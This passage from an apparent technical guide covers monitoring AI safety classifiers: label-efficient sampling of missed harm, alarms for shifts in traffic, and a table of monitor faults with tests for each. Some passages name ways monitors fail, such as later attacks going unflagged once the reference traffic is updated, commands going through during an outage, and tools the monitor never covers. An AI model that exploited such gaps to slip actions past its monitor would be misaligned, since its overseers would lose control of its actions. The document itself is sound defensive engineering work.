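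The most efficient split gives each band labels in proportion to its size times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of the band that is harmful. Here that means about 1,700 and 8,300 labels. Since nobody knows *p* in advance, Wei and colleagues first label a small pilot sample in each band. They tried this on 1.7 million news comments screened by a simple keyword filter. The filter was right about almost 95% of the comments but removed only a third of the toxic ones. To estimate the toxic share of the remaining comments to within 20%, they needed 2,247 labels with random sampling, or about 940 with eight bands and a pilot. On six Reddit forums, the method reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%.

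*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) also favours suspicious cases within each band. A case that is ten times as likely to enter the sample then counts a tenth as much in the estimate. For a classifier of handwritten digits that made errors 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way were worth about 900 random ones. For a breast cancer classifier, 50 labels were worth only about 80. Favouring suspicious cases without bands was no better than random sampling for that classifier, because the scores predicted the errors poorly. None of the tests involved safety monitors, so a builder should expect gains but not count on a ninefold one.

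### Alarms for changed traffic

Labels take time to collect, so a builder may also want an alarm that works without them. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (August 2026), Sandoval and Topcu tested one that uses the probes they trained to spot Llama Guard 3's wrong verdicts.

The alarm counts verdicts whose estimated chance of being correct is below 50%, and those below 95%, with separate counts for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. It estimates the normal rate for each of these four counts from 2,000 ordinary items. Each later item adds to or subtracts from the evidence that a rate has risen, and the alarm goes off when the evidence for any of the four passes a threshold. Sandoval and Topcu set the thresholds by replaying ordinary traffic, and accepted up to a 30% chance of a false alarm over 19,000 items.

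In their ten simulated campaigns, the new category's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They ran each campaign ten times and gave two simpler alarms the same allowance for false alarms. Score-KS compares the distribution of recent scores with that of ordinary traffic, and ATC counts items with confidence below a limit.

| Alarm | Detected, of 100 runs | Median share of the new category at first alarm | False alarms, of 90 runs without it |
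| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandoval and Topcu's | 100 | 11.5% | 14 |
| Score-KS | 100 | 13.4% | 0 |
| ATC | Not reported | Not reported | 90 |

ATC raised a false alarm every time because of a small, harmless difference. Low-confidence items made up 6.1% of the traffic used to set the threshold and 7.3% of the ordinary traffic that followed. With an allowance of 5% instead of 30%, ATC raised 8 false alarms in 90 runs.

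The probe-based alarm typically went off after about 7,300 items, about 420 of them from the new category, and score-KS went off about 1,200 items later. The probe-based alarm gave 14 false alarms in 90 runs. At that rate, an agent that runs 10,000 commands a day would set it off by mistake roughly every eleven days. Score-KS is probably the better starting point, because it compares scores and doesn't need access to the monitor's internals. But all 90 runs drew on one artificial stream, and real traffic also changes for harmless reasons, so either alarm could go off more often in practice. Neither is likely to detect harm doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic, so they can't replace the random sample.

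After each alarm, Sandoval and Topcu labelled new items and refitted the probes, typically using 600 labels. In 79 of 100 cases, the refitted probes were within 5 points of their original performance on both missed harm and needless blocks. But refitting often did little. The share of harm caught rose in 44 of the 79 cases, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8.

They then treated the new mixture of traffic as normal, which can make the alarm miss later attacks. In two of their five series of successive campaigns, the last campaign raised no alarm. By then, earlier attacks made up 43% of the "normal" traffic in one series and 54% in the other. A builder who updates the reference traffic should therefore keep the original and compare new traffic with both.

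### Common faults

Most of the faults a builder is likely to meet have a fairly cheap test:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The flag rate jumps, and scores on the fixed cases move too | The monitor or its prompt changed | Replay the fixed cases on the previous version |
| The flag rate jumps, but the fixed cases score as before | The traffic changed | Label about 100 of the new flags |
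| Most commands given 90% turn out to be harmless | The probability assumes the test set's base rate | Compare the base rate field with recent labels |
| One tool or interface never produces a flag | The monitor doesn't run there | Send a harmless test command that should be flagged, and compare the counts of commands and messages |
| Moving the threshold changes nothing | The monitor uses only a few distinct scores | Count the different scores in a day's log |
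| The program blocks grave but improbable harm and allows mild, probable harm | The program reads severity as probability | Score plain insults and ambiguous remarks about weapons |
| Commands go through during an outage | The code treats an empty value as zero | Send the program null, NaN and a late reply |
| Users report damage from commands with very low scores | A new kind of harm, or unfamiliar input marked as assessed | Label a random sample of low-scoring commands from the same tool |
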